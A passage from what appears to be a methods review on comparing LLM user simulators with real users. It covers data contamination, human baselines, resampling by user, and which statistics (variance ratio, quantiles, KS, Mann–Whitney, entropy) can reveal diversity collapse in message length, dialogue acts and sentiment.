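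Withholding an assistant from the training data is not a substitute for withholding people. In one test, Meshi and colleagues trained simulators only on conversations with the helpful assistant and then ran them with the poor one. This shows whether a simulator can adapt to an unfamiliar assistant. But if each person had four tasks, each independently routed to an assistant, more than 99% of those who talked to the poor assistant also talked to the helpful one. Almost everyone in the human comparison group could therefore have contributed to the training data.

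Developers also need a third group of people for tuning. If they adjust the temperature until the simulated variance matches that of the test users, the match is not evidence that the simulator reproduces human variance. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) describes a strict way to keep tuning and test data separate. The researchers used a fixed hash of each group's identifier to assign 400 human discussion groups to calibration and 100 to the final comparison. They registered both lists before running the held-out simulations and allowed tuning to only one outcome. They split the data by group because members of a group influence one another. For conversations with an assistant, the equivalent is to split the data by person.

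### Contamination: UserLM and WildChat

Training a simulator on the test data contaminates the comparison. UserLM shows how this can happen even when developers are careful. Naous and colleagues split WildChat by user and checked the opening messages, where only 4.19% of seven-word sequences overlapped between training and test.

Mehri and colleagues compared 24 simulators with real users, taking the real conversations from the same cleaned version of WildChat. UserLM-8b came closest to the real users on writing tasks, but they advise caution about its results because its training data overlap with their evaluation data.

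The overlap could be large. UserLM's training set contains about nine in ten of the cleaned conversations, so a uniform random sample of them would include about the same share of training data. Mehri and colleagues also gave each simulator the goal that GPT-4o had written for the real conversation, and UserLM was trained partly to predict the opening message from that same goal. It may therefore have recalled some real openings. Contamination of this kind can hide diversity collapse, because recalled human messages make the simulator's output look as varied as human writing.

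Nobody knows how much the overlap helped. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) also expected UserLM to have an advantage, because some of their thousand real conversations came from WildChat. Scoring UserLM separately on conversations from its training users and its test users would be a simple check.

Testing a simulator on a different dataset avoids overlap with its training data but also changes the population. UserLM-8b was trained on neither the unseen WildChat users nor PRISM, yet its perplexity was 4.33 on the former and 7.42 on the latter. The increase therefore reflects different people and conversations, not the removal of training overlap.

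Collecting new conversations is the safest option. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people and kept their conversations out of simulator training. They recommend using one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and a separate set to evaluate it.

### Matching the task, the assistant and the ending

If simulated users pursue different tasks from real users, a difference in subject matter can be mistaken for a difference in behaviour. Mehri et al. and Liu et al. both extract the goal from each recorded conversation and have the simulator pursue it in a new one.

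The amount of detail in the task also matters. Zhou and colleagues asked people to play customers from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, following the task instructions written for its simulated users. This gives people and simulators closely matched tasks, but the people are acting a part. ConvApparel's participants followed their own tastes, which is more natural, but a simulator told only to find footwear has to invent preferences. If every simulated shopper asks for black trainers, varying the wording of their requests won't restore the missing variety in what they want.

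Users respond to what the assistant writes, so human and simulated users should talk to the same assistant. ConvApparel does this, but researchers who rely on old conversations often cannot. WildChat's users talked to ChatGPT, while Mehri and colleagues' simulators talked to Qwen3.5-122B, so some of the gap they measured may come from the change of assistant. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, used the original assistants where they could and otherwise substituted models from the same family and size class. This is a reasonable compromise, but it leaves some uncertainty about the cause of any gap.

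Stopping rules can distort a comparison in either direction. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, the normal simulator wrote more turns than real users did. When the researchers deliberately cut its sessions short, it had less chance to inspect the work and ask for corrections, so it did the job worse. But its sessions were closer to human length, and some of its scores for resembling the human population rose.

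Length limits can also make simulated conversations appear to have collapsed when they haven't. Liu and colleagues made every simulator continue until the fourth turn and stopped it after the tenth. The minimum is fair, because they had selected real conversations with at least four turns, but the maximum cuts off any longer simulated conversations. The study of group discussions capped simulated groups at 25 messages, the human median, so no simulated group could talk longer than a typical human one. A study of variety should set its cap above the length of nearly all the human conversations and report how many simulated ones reach it.

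The interface can also affect how conversations end. Participants in ConvApparel who wanted to leave were instructed to send a message saying why and then click a button. A simulator that stopped without explaining why would write one message fewer, which is a large difference when the average conversation has three and a half turns.

### Running full conversations and recording the settings

In a single-turn test, researchers give the simulator a human-written conversation history and compare its next message with the human's. The test takes few resources, and both messages follow the same history. Each history has only one human reply, but researchers can compare the spread of simulated and human messages across thousands of histories.

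In a full conversation, the simulator's messages change the assistant's replies, so the recorded human message is no longer the correct reference for the simulator's next message. Researchers have to compare simulated and human conversations as groups, or check whether each simulated user kept to the original goal.

Together, the two tests help locate a fault. If single messages vary too little, the cause is what the model learned or how the developer samples from it. If single messages vary as much as human ones but full conversations vary less than human ones, the simulator may not be playing the same user consistently, or small errors may be building up.

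UserLM's published tests don't show whether the conversations it produces by itself have a similar range of lengths to human ones. The test of when it stops used recorded human conversations, and Naous and colleagues disabled its ending token in the full simulated conversations.

Readers also need the generation settings: the model version, prompt, temperature, truncation, length limits, blocked words and rules for rejecting messages. Liu and colleagues kept UserLM's recommended filters, including the limit of 25 words per message. UserLM then wrote an average of 90 words per conversation, compared with 150 for real users. It could write at most ten messages, which capped each conversation at 250 words. Real users averaged about 21 words per message, so many of their messages were probably longer than the filter allowed. The shortfall is therefore weak evidence of what UserLM learned.

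It is best to run the simulator twice, once with its usual settings and once at a temperature of 1 with no truncation or filters. The first run shows the output that developers will get, and the second comes closer to the distribution that the model learned. Researchers should also keep the rejected messages so that they can measure how much the filters discard, since discarding 2% of the output matters much less than discarding 40%.

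### Building a human-to-human baseline

To measure how much two groups of real users differ, Meshi and colleagues drew two non-overlapping sets of 300 human conversations with the helpful assistant. They compared the sets using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The statistic was 0.033 for the number of turns and 0.045 for the number of words. The fine-tuned simulator's distances from the human data were far larger, at 0.622 for turns and 0.230 for words.

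A single pair of samples gives only a rough estimate of the noise. For a continuous measure, two independent samples of 300 from the same population have an average KS of about 0.07, and values up to about 0.11 are not unusual, so the 0.045 for words was slightly low by chance. The largest KS across all eleven measures was 0.095, for accepting a recommendation, with a p-value of 0.031. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because eleven independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 43% of the time by chance.

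It is better to repeat the split many times and see how often two human groups differ by as much as the simulator and the humans do. Each human sample should be as large as the simulated one, because small samples differ more by chance. Researchers should also divide people rather than conversations. Meshi and colleagues sampled conversations, so the same person could appear in both sets. If every participant had the same number of conversations with the helpful assistant, more than a fifth of the conversations in one set would come from someone who also appeared in the other. This overlap makes the two sets more alike than sets from two separate groups of people would be.

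Other baselines include more sources of human variation. Zhou and colleagues collected three batches of conversations on the same 165 tasks, each from a different group of people, so their baseline includes differences between the groups as well as chance variation. On their index of similarity to human users, where 100 is a perfect match, people scored 92.7 against one another and the best simulator scored 76.0. The human score varied by measure, from 87.4 for communication style to 97.9 for how people share information. A simulator score of 87 would therefore be about human level for communication style but clearly below it for information sharing.

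Mehri and colleagues paired each real conversation with another by a different user who had a similar goal. On a measure of divergence where 0 means identical distributions, the two human sets differed by 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing, while every simulator scored at least 0.24 on both. But both human sets came from conversations with ChatGPT, and the simulators talked to a different assistant, so this baseline does not account for the effect of changing the assistant.

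### Resampling by user

Several conversations by one person contain less information than the same number by different people. Someone who writes tersely about shoes will probably write tersely about coats. Suppose each person contributes m conversations, and a share ρ of the variance in some measure lies between people. For estimating an average, n conversations are then worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

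independent ones. ConvApparel has about 4.6 conversations per person. If half the variance in message length were between people, its 4,146 conversations would be worth about 1,500 independent ones. A confidence interval that ignored this would be too narrow, and the true one would be about 1.7 times as wide.

The usual solution is a bootstrap that resamples people:

1. Draw 897 people at random from the 897 participants, with replacement, so that some come up more than once and others not at all.
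2. Include all of a person's conversations each time that person comes up.
3. Compute the statistic, such as the variance ratio.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

This works for averages and variance ratios. It works less well for distances such as KS, which cannot be negative and which resampling tends to inflate. Repeated splits of the human users are a better guide for these distances.

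Resampling should draw whole tasks rather than individual simulated conversations, because attempts at the same task resemble one another. For example, Naous and colleagues ran 650 conversations with UserLM on coding and mathematics, ten for each of 65 tasks. If each simulated conversation has a human counterpart, drawing a person should include both that person's conversations and the simulated counterparts.

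*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* uses 351 sessions from 348 people, so its sessions are almost independent. But data with so few repeat participants cannot show how much of the variation is between people and how much is within one person. ConvApparel's repeated tasks make it possible to separate the two, although some of the variation within a person comes from the change of task or assistant.

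Researchers also have to decide whether heavy users should count for more. Kantharuban and Mueller point out that each session has equal weight in their training data, so the mixture need not match the people in a particular study. If one person has 90 conversations and ten others have one each, that person supplies 90% of the conversations despite being one of eleven users. Weighting conversations equally is right for simulating a service's traffic, but simulating its customers requires weighting each person equally. A simulator trained on the raw conversations could reproduce its training data perfectly and still fail a comparison that gives each person equal weight.

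## Comparing message length, conversation length and dialogue acts

Message length, the number of turns and the mix of dialogue acts are the easiest parts of user behaviour to count. Summarising the counts is harder, because a statistic that detects a difference between simulated and human users may not show whether the simulated users vary too little.

### Four statistics and ten messages

Suppose five people write messages of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 63 words, and a simulator given the same tasks writes messages of 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24 words. Both sets average 20 words, but the simulator produces no terse or long-winded users.

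The variance ratio measures this loss directly. For human lengths x₁, …, xₙ with mean x̄ and simulated lengths y₁, …, yₘ with mean ȳ, it is

R = [Σ(yⱼ − ȳ)² / m] / [Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / n]

The squared deviations add up to 40 for the simulator and 2,498 for the humans, so R is 0.016.

A few extreme values can dominate this ratio. The 63-word message alone accounts for 74% of the human variance, and without it R would be 0.17. The relative standard error of a variance estimated from n independent conversations is about √((κ − 1)/n), where κ is the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. For 300 conversations, that is 8% if lengths follow a normal distribution (κ = 3) but 40% if κ is 50, which a few pasted documents can produce. In an example of this problem from *Controllable User Simulation*, one label-conditioned simulator had a variance ratio of 1.76 for total words in two-turn conversations,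 with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 3.00, so its variance might have been a third of the human variance or three times as much.

The ratio also depends on things other than variety. Halving the length of every message divides the variance by four, so a simulator can look collapsed just because its messages are short. Comparing the variances of the logarithms of the lengths removes this effect. Ending conversations early also lowers the ratio, because total length varies more in longer conversations. Among the human shoppers in *Controllable User Simulation*, the variance of the total word count was 185 in two-turn conversations and 975 in five-turn ones.

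Quantiles show where in the range the two groups differ. Let F(x) be the share of human messages with at most x words, and G(x) the same share for the simulator. The quantile Q(p) is the smallest length that at least a share p of messages do not exceed:

Q(p) = min{x : F(x) ≥ p}

The humans' and the simulator's messages have the same mean length, but the simulator's vary much less. The 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 2, 10 and 63 words for the humans and 16, 20 and 24 for the simulator, so the simulator's median message is twice as long.

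Real comparisons can have the same mixture of errors. In *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a study of customer-service assistants, real customers took a median of three turns and prompted simulators took six. But the study capped simulated conversations at eight turns, and a quarter of them reached the cap, while at least 5% of real conversations ran to ten turns or more. Comparing medians would have shown that the typical simulated conversation was too long, but not that the longest ones were too short.

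Such caps are common. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) stops simulated conversations at five turns, which it reports covers 91% of WildChat conversations. With this cap, quantiles above the 91st percentile are meaningless, and the variance in turns cannot exceed 4, which it reaches when half the users stop after one turn and half after five.

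Quantiles give no information beyond the highest percentile that researchers report, and they are coarse for turn counts because many percentiles fall on the same whole number.

In the same notation, the KS statistic, the largest gap between the two curves, is

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

In the example, the largest gap lies between 10 and 16 words. Three of the five human messages are 10 words or shorter and none of the simulated ones are, so D is 0.6. Because D uses the absolute value of the gap, it would still be 0.6 if the simulator had written the varied messages and the humans the uniform ones, whereas R would be 62.

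The signed gap, F − G, is more useful. A simulator that is too narrow writes too few short messages and too few long ones, so G tends to lie below F at short lengths and above it at long lengths. In the example, F − G goes from +0.6 at 10 words to −0.2 at 24. If the simulator's messages are just too long, G lies below F throughout. Plotting both curves makes the two cases easy to distinguish.

If D is above 0.5, the two groups have different medians, whether or not their spreads also differ. When two groups have the same median, both curves are at or below 0.5 before it and at or above 0.5 from there on, so they can't be more than 0.5 apart.

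The Mann–Whitney test asks which group tends to have larger values. It takes every possible pair of one human and one simulated message and counts the pairs in which the simulated message is longer, with ties counting as half. Dividing that count, U, by the number of pairs gives

A = U / (nm)

which is 0.5 when neither group tends to write more. In the example, the simulated message is longer in 17 of the 25 pairs and there is one tie, so A is 0.70. The test has detected the higher median, not the narrow spread. If the human lengths were 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 and the simulated ones 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32, A would be exactly 0.5 despite a variance ratio of 0.01.

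The table compares the collapsed simulator with another that writes exactly ten words more than each of the five people.

| Statistic | Collapsed: 16, 18, 20, 22, 24 | Shifted: 12, 15, 20, 30, 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (humans: 20) | 20 | 30 |
| Variance ratio | 0.016 | 1 |
| 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles (humans: 2, 10, 63) | 16, 20, 24 | 12, 20, 73 |
| KS | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mann–Whitney A | 0.70 | 0.74 |

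The two simulators have identical KS and nearly identical A, although one has lost almost all human variety and the other has lost none. A study that reports only these two statistics therefore can't establish diversity collapse.

Researchers often report the Mann–Whitney test as a p-value, which depends on the number of conversations as well as the size of the difference. With 300 simulated conversations and 3,300 human ones, roughly the numbers available for ConvApparel's helpful assistant, an A of 0.534 is enough for p to fall below 0.05. A tiny p-value in such a comparison shows that a difference exists, but the difference may still be small.

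All four statistics are also computed on one measure at a time, so they may not show when a change in one measure offsets a change in another. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, rewarded a simulator for fooling a fixed classifier that separated real users from simulated ones. Within 75 training steps, the simulator was writing much longer messages in fewer turns. Total words per conversation could have stayed close to normal even though message length and number of turns were both wrong.

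### ConvApparel's three simulators

Meshi and colleagues ran three simulators, one prompted, one example-retrieving and one fine-tuned, for 300 conversations with each of their two shopping assistants. They compared the numbers of turns, words and dialogue acts, using an LLM judge to count the acts in each conversation. The acts include stating a preference, accepting or rejecting a recommendation, criticising an item, and greeting or thanking the assistant. The judge agreed with human observers about 81% of the time on whether a shopper had accepted a recommendation. If the judge errs randomly and equally often on human and simulated shoppers, the measured gaps between them are smaller than the true gaps.

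These are the KS distances from human shoppers with the helpful assistant:

| Measure | Prompted | Example-retrieving | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.791 | 0.343 | 0.622 |
| User words | 0.461 | 0.419 | 0.230 |
| Turns with a question | 0.442 | 0.242 | 0.098 |
| Stating a preference | 0.250 | 0.097 | 0.267 |
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.305 | 0.197 | 0.183 |
| Rejecting a recommendation | 0.084 | 0.088 | 0.105 |
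| Criticising an item | 0.065 | 0.043 | 0.053 |
| Greeting or thanking | 0.074 | 0.227 | 0.260 |
| Other | 0.355 | 0.018 | 0.158 |

Fine-tuning halved the simulator's distance from people on user words and reduced it on turns, though only to 0.622. On greetings and thanks, the fine-tuned simulator was much further from people than the prompted one, at 0.260 against 0.074. It was also slightly further away on stating preferences and rejecting recommendations. The fine-tuned simulator was closer to people on eight of the eleven measures, which include positive and negative feedback, not shown in the table. Two samples of human shoppers differed by at most 0.095, so most of the larger gaps are well beyond sampling noise.

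The example-retrieving simulator was closer to people than the fine-tuned one on seven of the eleven measures, according to the KS values that Meshi and colleagues report. The fine-tuned simulator was closer on three (user words, questions and acceptances), and the two tied on one. However, Meshi and colleagues write that the fine-tuned simulator was closer on eight. The retrieved examples came from ConvApparel, which may have helped the example-retrieving simulator. Still, with the helpful assistant, showing a general model three similar conversations at each turn worked at least as well as training on all the conversations.

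The KS distances are not comparable from row to row. Turn counts are small whole numbers, so a modest error can produce a large KS. If every simulated shopper took one more turn than a human counterpart, KS would equal the share of people who had the most common number of turns. Act counts grow with the length of the conversation, so a simulator that talks for too long will state more preferences even if it states them at the human rate per turn. Dividing the counts by the number of turns before comparing them adjusts for this.

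The prompted simulator's conversations almost certainly ran for too many turns, although the KS statistic doesn't show the direction of the error. Most human conversations ended within three turns, so stopping early could produce a gap of 0.791 only if at least 79% of prompted shoppers left after one or two messages. In a later summary, Meshi and colleagues also describe these shoppers as unnaturally patient with the poor assistant.

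That reasoning doesn't settle how to read the fine-tuned simulator's 0.622, which could mean that most of its shoppers left within two turns or that most stayed too long. Either way, the gap exceeds 0.5, so the typical conversation had the wrong length. The average is shifted, and the spread may or may not be wrong as well. The later summary lists "overly predictable turn-taking" among the things that give fine-tuned simulators away. That sounds like too little variety, but it describes what makes the conversations detectable, and neither the KS nor the Mann–Whitney test can confirm it. The 0.230 for user words and the 0.260 for greetings and thanks are equally ambiguous. The fine-tuned shoppers might thank the assistant too often or hardly ever.

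KS can also be misleadingly small for rare acts, because it cannot exceed the share of conversations that contain the act in whichever group performs it more often. If an act appears in 2% of human conversations and the simulator never performs it, KS is only 0.02.

This may have happened with negative feedback, which the judge's instructions define as general negative comments about the interaction or the suggestions. With the helpful assistant, the example-retrieving and fine-tuned simulators have the same KS (0.006) and p-value (0.167). They would match like this if neither gave negative feedback in any of its 300 conversations and about 0.6% of people did. With the poor assistant, the fine-tuned simulator's KS is 0.022 and its p-value is 0.010, which fits a human rate of about 2.2% and, again, a simulated rate of zero. At that human rate, 300 conversations would have contained six or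 seven instances. One of the smallest distances in the comparison may therefore reflect a complete loss of coverage.

For rare acts, it is better to report the two rates and the number of conversations each is based on. A developer who wants to know how an assistant handles complaints needs to know that the simulator produced none, and a KS of 0.022 doesn't show that.

### An assistant absent from the training data

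The table gives the results of Meshi and colleagues' test with the poor assistant, as KS distances between the simulators and people who talked to that assistant. "Helpful only" means the simulator learned or retrieved only from conversations with the helpful assistant, and "all data" means it used conversations with both.

| Measure | Prompted | Retrieving, all data | Retrieving, helpful only | Fine-tuned, all data | Fine-tuned, helpful only |
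|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.872 | 0.542 | 0.649 | 0.673 | 0.436 |
| User words | 0.755 | 0.575 | 0.557 | 0.217 | 0.154 |
| Turns with a question | 0.333 | 0.210 | 0.083 | 0.082 | 0.055 |
| Stating a preference | 0.838 | 0.467 | 0.500 | 0.443 | 0.243 |
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.201 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.075 | 0.015 |
| Rejecting a recommendation | 0.115 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.108 | 0.088 |
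| Greeting or thanking | 0.068 | 0.165 | 0.147 | 0.157 | 0.177 |

The simulator fine-tuned without conversations with the poor assistant was closer to people than the prompted simulator on nine of the eleven measures. It accepted recommendations at almost exactly the same rate as people did. This is good evidence that fine-tuning taught the model something about how shoppers react, not just what they wrote to one assistant. Greetings and thanks remained an exception.

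This simulator was also closer to people than its counterpart with retrieval on eight of the eleven measures. The paper's text again reverses the comparison and describes the simulator with retrieval as closer on those eight.

The fine-tuned simulator was better at imitating people talking to the poor assistant when its training data left out those conversations. Compared with the version trained on conversations with both assistants, the version trained only on those with the helpful one was closer to people on eight measures, tied on two and further away on one. Its gap in turns was 0.436, compared with 0.673 for the version trained on both. It is hard to see why leaving out the relevant conversations would help, so a more likely explanation is that separate training runs produce noticeably different simulators. If so, a difference of 0.2 between two methods may be partly due to chance.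 Training each simulator several times would show how much the results vary between runs.

Of the results in these tables, the one for user words comes closest to showing a difference in spread. For the fine-tuned simulator trained on the helpful assistant, the Mann–Whitney p-value is 0.241, so simulated shoppers show no clear tendency to write more or less than people. Yet KS is 0.154, and with about 300 simulated and 830 human conversations, values above roughly 0.09 should arise by chance less than 5% of the time. When two distributions differ but neither group tends to have higher values, the curves usually cross, with one group more spread out than the other. The example-retrieving simulator shows the same pattern for user words in the reverse experiment, where it used examples from the poor assistant and talked to the helpful one, with a p-value of 0.064 and a KS of 0.237.

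Neither result shows which group was more spread out. A variance ratio or three percentiles would show this, and anyone can compute the human figures from the public dataset.

### Unlabelled fine-tuning on WildChat

*Controllable User Simulation* gives the clearest published figures on the direction of the errors, and includes an unlabelled SFT simulator as a baseline. The researchers fine-tuned a Gemini 2.5 model on the user messages in WildChat's multi-turn conversations. The figures are based on an LLM judge's decisions about whether each conversation contained each kind of behaviour.

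| Measure | Humans | Unlabelled SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | 4.31 | 3.55 |
| Words per turn | 113.3 | 85.6 |
| Longest message (words, average over conversations) | 252.5 | 137.1 |
| Step-by-step refinement of a request | 48.4% | 32.3% |
| Implicit acceptance of an answer | 20.6% | 10.9% |
| Asking for clarification | 9.7% | 7.5% |
| Pushback | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Highly detailed requests | 11.5% | 11.3% |
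| Correcting the assistant's errors | 17.0% | 21.7% |
| Task left unresolved | 85.4% | 91.1% |

The simulated users stop too early and write too little. Their conversations have 18% fewer turns, and their messages are 24% shorter. Gul and colleagues give an example in which UserLM-8b also ends the conversation before telling the assistant everything the task requires. They penalized early stopping when they trained their own simulator further.

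These measures are all averages and shares, so they can establish that the average has shifted but can't prove that the simulated users vary too little. A mean of 3.55 turns could come from a population in which 45% of users take three turns and 55% take four, with a variance of about 0.25, or from one in which about 91% take two turns and 9% take twenty, with a variance of about 25. The first would be a severe collapse and the second probably too much spread, but the table would list the same mean for both.

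Readers can't recover the spread from the reported confidence interval, which extends only 0.06 words either side of the human mean of 113.33. The half-width of a 95% interval around a mean is about 1.96 standard deviations divided by the square root of the sample size. Even if the standard deviation were as low as 100 words, an interval that narrow would require over ten million conversations, far more than WildChat has.

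The drop in the longest message, from 252 words to 137, looks more like evidence of collapse, since it concerns the extreme of each conversation. But fewer turns lower the maximum by themselves, because each conversation has fewer chances to include a long message. If message lengths followed an exponential distribution with mean μ, the expected longest of T messages would be

μ(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T)

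which is 2.08μ for four turns and 1.83μ for three, a fall of 12%. The simulator's messages are also shorter on average, which lowers the maximum again. Applying both reductions to the human figure of 252 gives about 168 words, and the simulator's figure is 137.

Some of the drop therefore still seems unexplained. A human user may paste in a long document and then type "shorter please" in the same conversation. The longest message in a human conversation averages 2.2 times the mean words per turn, compared with only 1.6 times in a simulated one. This suggests that the simulator's message lengths vary too little within a conversation. The evidence is tentative because real message lengths have a heavier tail than the exponential distribution, and the loss of a few enormous pastes could account for much of the difference. It also doesn't show whether simulated users differ enough from one another.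 To measure that, researchers would need the percentiles of words per conversation, ideally among conversations with the same number of turns.

Shorter conversations affect the dialogue acts as well. A user can refine a request only after the assistant has answered, so a conversation of T turns has T − 1 opportunities. If the chance of refining is h at each one, the share of conversations with any refinement is

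1 − (1 − h)^(T−1)

Humans refine their request in 48.4% of conversations, which average 4.31 turns, so their h is about 0.18. A simulator with the same h and an average of 3.55 turns would refine its request in about 40% of conversations. The actual figure is 32.3%, so the simulator's shorter conversations explain roughly half of the gap, and its lower tendency to refine at each turn explains the rest. This estimate is rough because it treats every conversation as having the average length, but it shows why a rate per conversation is hard to interpret when the numbers of turns differ.

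Prompted simulators refine even less. In the same experiments, those given descriptions of real conversations refined in 18% to 20% of their conversations. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, found a similar contrast when they asked 146 people and a set of prompted simulators to plan trips, recipes, gifts and courses of study. People more often worked step by step, while the simulators more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. An LLM sorted the conversations into the two types, and its labels matched a manual check 96% of the time. The people talked to assistants from several companies and the simulators only to GPT models, which may have contributed to the difference. Still, both studies suggest that prompted simulators largely lose the human habit of working step by step, and unlabelled SFT seems to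 recover part of it.

The fine-tuned simulator, by contrast, corrected the assistant more often than people did (in 21.7% of conversations, compared with 17.0%), even though its shorter conversations gave it fewer chances to do so. A general loss of critical behaviour can't explain these results, because a simulator that had simply become bland and agreeable would correct the assistant less often.

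In the table, the simulator corrects the assistant more often, accepts fewer of its answers and leaves more tasks unresolved than WildChat's real users do, but these differences may come from the assistant. The real users talked to ChatGPT, whereas the simulator talked to a Gemini model that the researchers had fine-tuned to imitate ChatGPT's replies. If the Gemini model made more mistakes than ChatGPT, even a perfectly realistic simulator would show all three differences. To separate the simulator's behaviour from the assistant's quality, researchers could count the assistant's errors in both sets of conversations and compare the share that users corrected.

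## Measuring sentiment and style

Counting dialogue acts doesn't distinguish a user who corrects an assistant good-humouredly from one who does so furiously. Researchers compare moods by sorting messages into categories such as anger and joy, or by asking an LLM judge for a score. They compare styles by counting shared words, or by converting messages into embeddings and measuring the distances between them.

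### What an average mood leaves out

Meshi and colleagues had their judge score each shopper's sentiment from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The table shows scores on that scale for 100 invented human conversations and three invented simulators.

| Population | Conversations scoring 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Mean | Variance ratio | Entropy (bits) | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
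| Humans | 10, 15, 50, 15, 10 | 3.0 | 1 | 1.99 | 0 |
| Muted | 0, 5, 90, 5, 0 | 3.0 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Polarised | 30, 0, 40, 0, 30 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.57 | 0.40 |
| Cheerful | 10, 15, 10, 15, 50 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.99 | 0.40 |

The muted simulator matches the average sentiment of human users but produces no furious or delighted ones, so a developer who relied on it would not find out how an assistant handles angry users. The polarised simulator matches the same average but produces too many users at both extremes.

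Entropy measures how evenly a population is spread over the categories. If pₖ is the share of conversations in category k, then

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Entropy is zero when all conversations fall into one category and 2.32 bits when they divide equally among five. It is lower for the muted simulator than for people, but it doesn't depend on what the categories mean. The polarised simulator also has lower entropy than people, although its moods are more extreme. The cheerful simulator has the same entropy as people because it has the same five shares in a different order.

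Total variation distance, which Liu and colleagues use to compare emotions, is

½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

where qₖ is the simulator's share. It gives the fraction of conversations that would have to change category for the two histograms to match. All three simulators score 0.40, so this distance measures the size of a mismatch but not its kind. The histogram itself is more useful than any of these summaries, and it takes up only one row of a table.

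Interpreting entropy also requires knowing what the scores describe. *Controllable User Simulation* reports entropies as evidence that prompted simulators lose behavioural diversity. These are entropies of a judge's scores for how well each user matched a written description. Prompted simulators had lower entropy than real users for descriptions of persona and goal (0.73 against 1.04) and of cognitive traits (0.64 against 1.10), but higher entropy for descriptions of the whole scenario (0.93 against 0.75).

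Even the two low figures are weak evidence of collapse. A simulator that played a thousand different people perfectly would get the top score every time, so the entropy of its scores would be zero. Low entropy here means the simulators followed their descriptions with unusual consistency, which is a different fault from all behaving alike.

### Testing the judge

ConvApparel includes participants' own ratings, which allow an unusually direct test of an LLM judge. Like the participants, the judge rated the helpful assistant as more satisfying and less frustrating than the poor one. But it exaggerated the difference, giving the helpful assistant higher satisfaction and lower frustration than its users had reported. Participants' satisfaction ratings averaged 0.38 with the helpful assistant and 0.23 with the poor one.

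The judge did much worse on individual conversations. Meshi and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which takes pairs of conversations and checks whether two raters put them in the same order. With C pairs in the same order and D in opposite orders, and leaving ties aside,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

| Raters compared | Satisfaction | Frustration |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge and the user | 0.165 | 0.168 |
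| Human observer and the user | 0.155 | 0.120 |
| LLM judge and human observer | 0.579 | 0.485 |

A tau of 0.165 means that the judge and the user agreed on the order about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Human observers did no better, yet they and the judge agreed with each other on satisfaction about 79% of the time. Most of the judge's error therefore seems to come from what people don't write, since an annoyed shopper can leave without complaining.

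Some of the disagreement may also come from how the ratings were collected. Participants could tick any of 13 feelings for each turn, but the question was optional and had no "neutral" box, so a blank could mean that the participant had no strong feeling or skipped the question. The judge instead gave each conversation a single score.

This weakness matters less when testing simulators. A simulated user has no private mood to report, and an assistant receives only the text, so the fair comparison is between the moods that people and simulators express. The judge rates expressed mood much as a human observer does, but its scores are poor evidence of how satisfied any particular person was.

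Random errors by the judge are a bigger problem when the question is about spread. If they are equally large for human and simulated conversations, they add the same amount to both variances and pull the ratio of simulated to human variance towards 1. For example, if a simulator's moods have a quarter of the human variance, and the judge's errors have the same variance as the human moods, the measured ratio is (0.25 + 1)/(1 + 1), or about 0.63, instead of 0.25, which makes a severe collapse look mild.

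The judge's errors may also differ between simulated and human text. Liu and colleagues found that simulated users tended to express more emotion than real ones, often joy, though six of their seven simulators were prompted rather than fine-tuned. A judge can easily recognise openly stated delight, but may score an equally pleased person who types "ok thanks" as neutral. Simulated moods would then look more varied than human ones even if the actual range were the same.

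ConvApparel can't reveal such a bias, because only its human participants rated their own feelings. A better check would be to have human observers label a sample of human and simulated conversations without knowing which is which. Researchers could then see whether the judge makes the same errors on both.

Emotion classifiers have a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues used one that labels each sentence as anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or neutral, and they counted a sentence as neutral whenever the classifier was less than 75% confident. Mild irritation will often be counted as neutral, so their emotion rates mostly reflect feelings that users stated plainly.

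### Tone after unlabelled fine-tuning

*Controllable User Simulation* reports how often an LLM judge found three kinds of tone in WildChat conversations and in simulated ones. The column for prompted simulators covers four versions, each with a different kind of description of the user. The last column gives the calculated rate for human users if their conversations were as short as those of the unlabelled SFT simulator.

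| Share of conversations containing | Humans | Unlabelled SFT | Prompted | Humans, if conversations were shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playfulness | 7.0% | 3.5% | 1.5–2.5% | 5.8% |
| Complaints | 4.1% | 3.0% | 1.5–2.1% | 3.2% |
| Pushback | 2.1% | 1.8% | 1.1–1.5% | 1.6% |

Fine-tuning brings the rates of all three tones closer to human rates than prompting does, but the tones are still rarer in the fine-tuned simulator than in people. They are rarest in the prompted simulators, even though those simulators' conversations were longer than the human ones and gave more opportunities for the tones to appear.

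The calculation makes the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for refining requests, except that users can be playful in their first message too. On these assumptions, the simulator's shorter conversations account for nearly all of the drop in complaints, and would lower pushback by more than it actually fell. They would lower playfulness only to 5.8%, but the simulator's rate is 3.5%.

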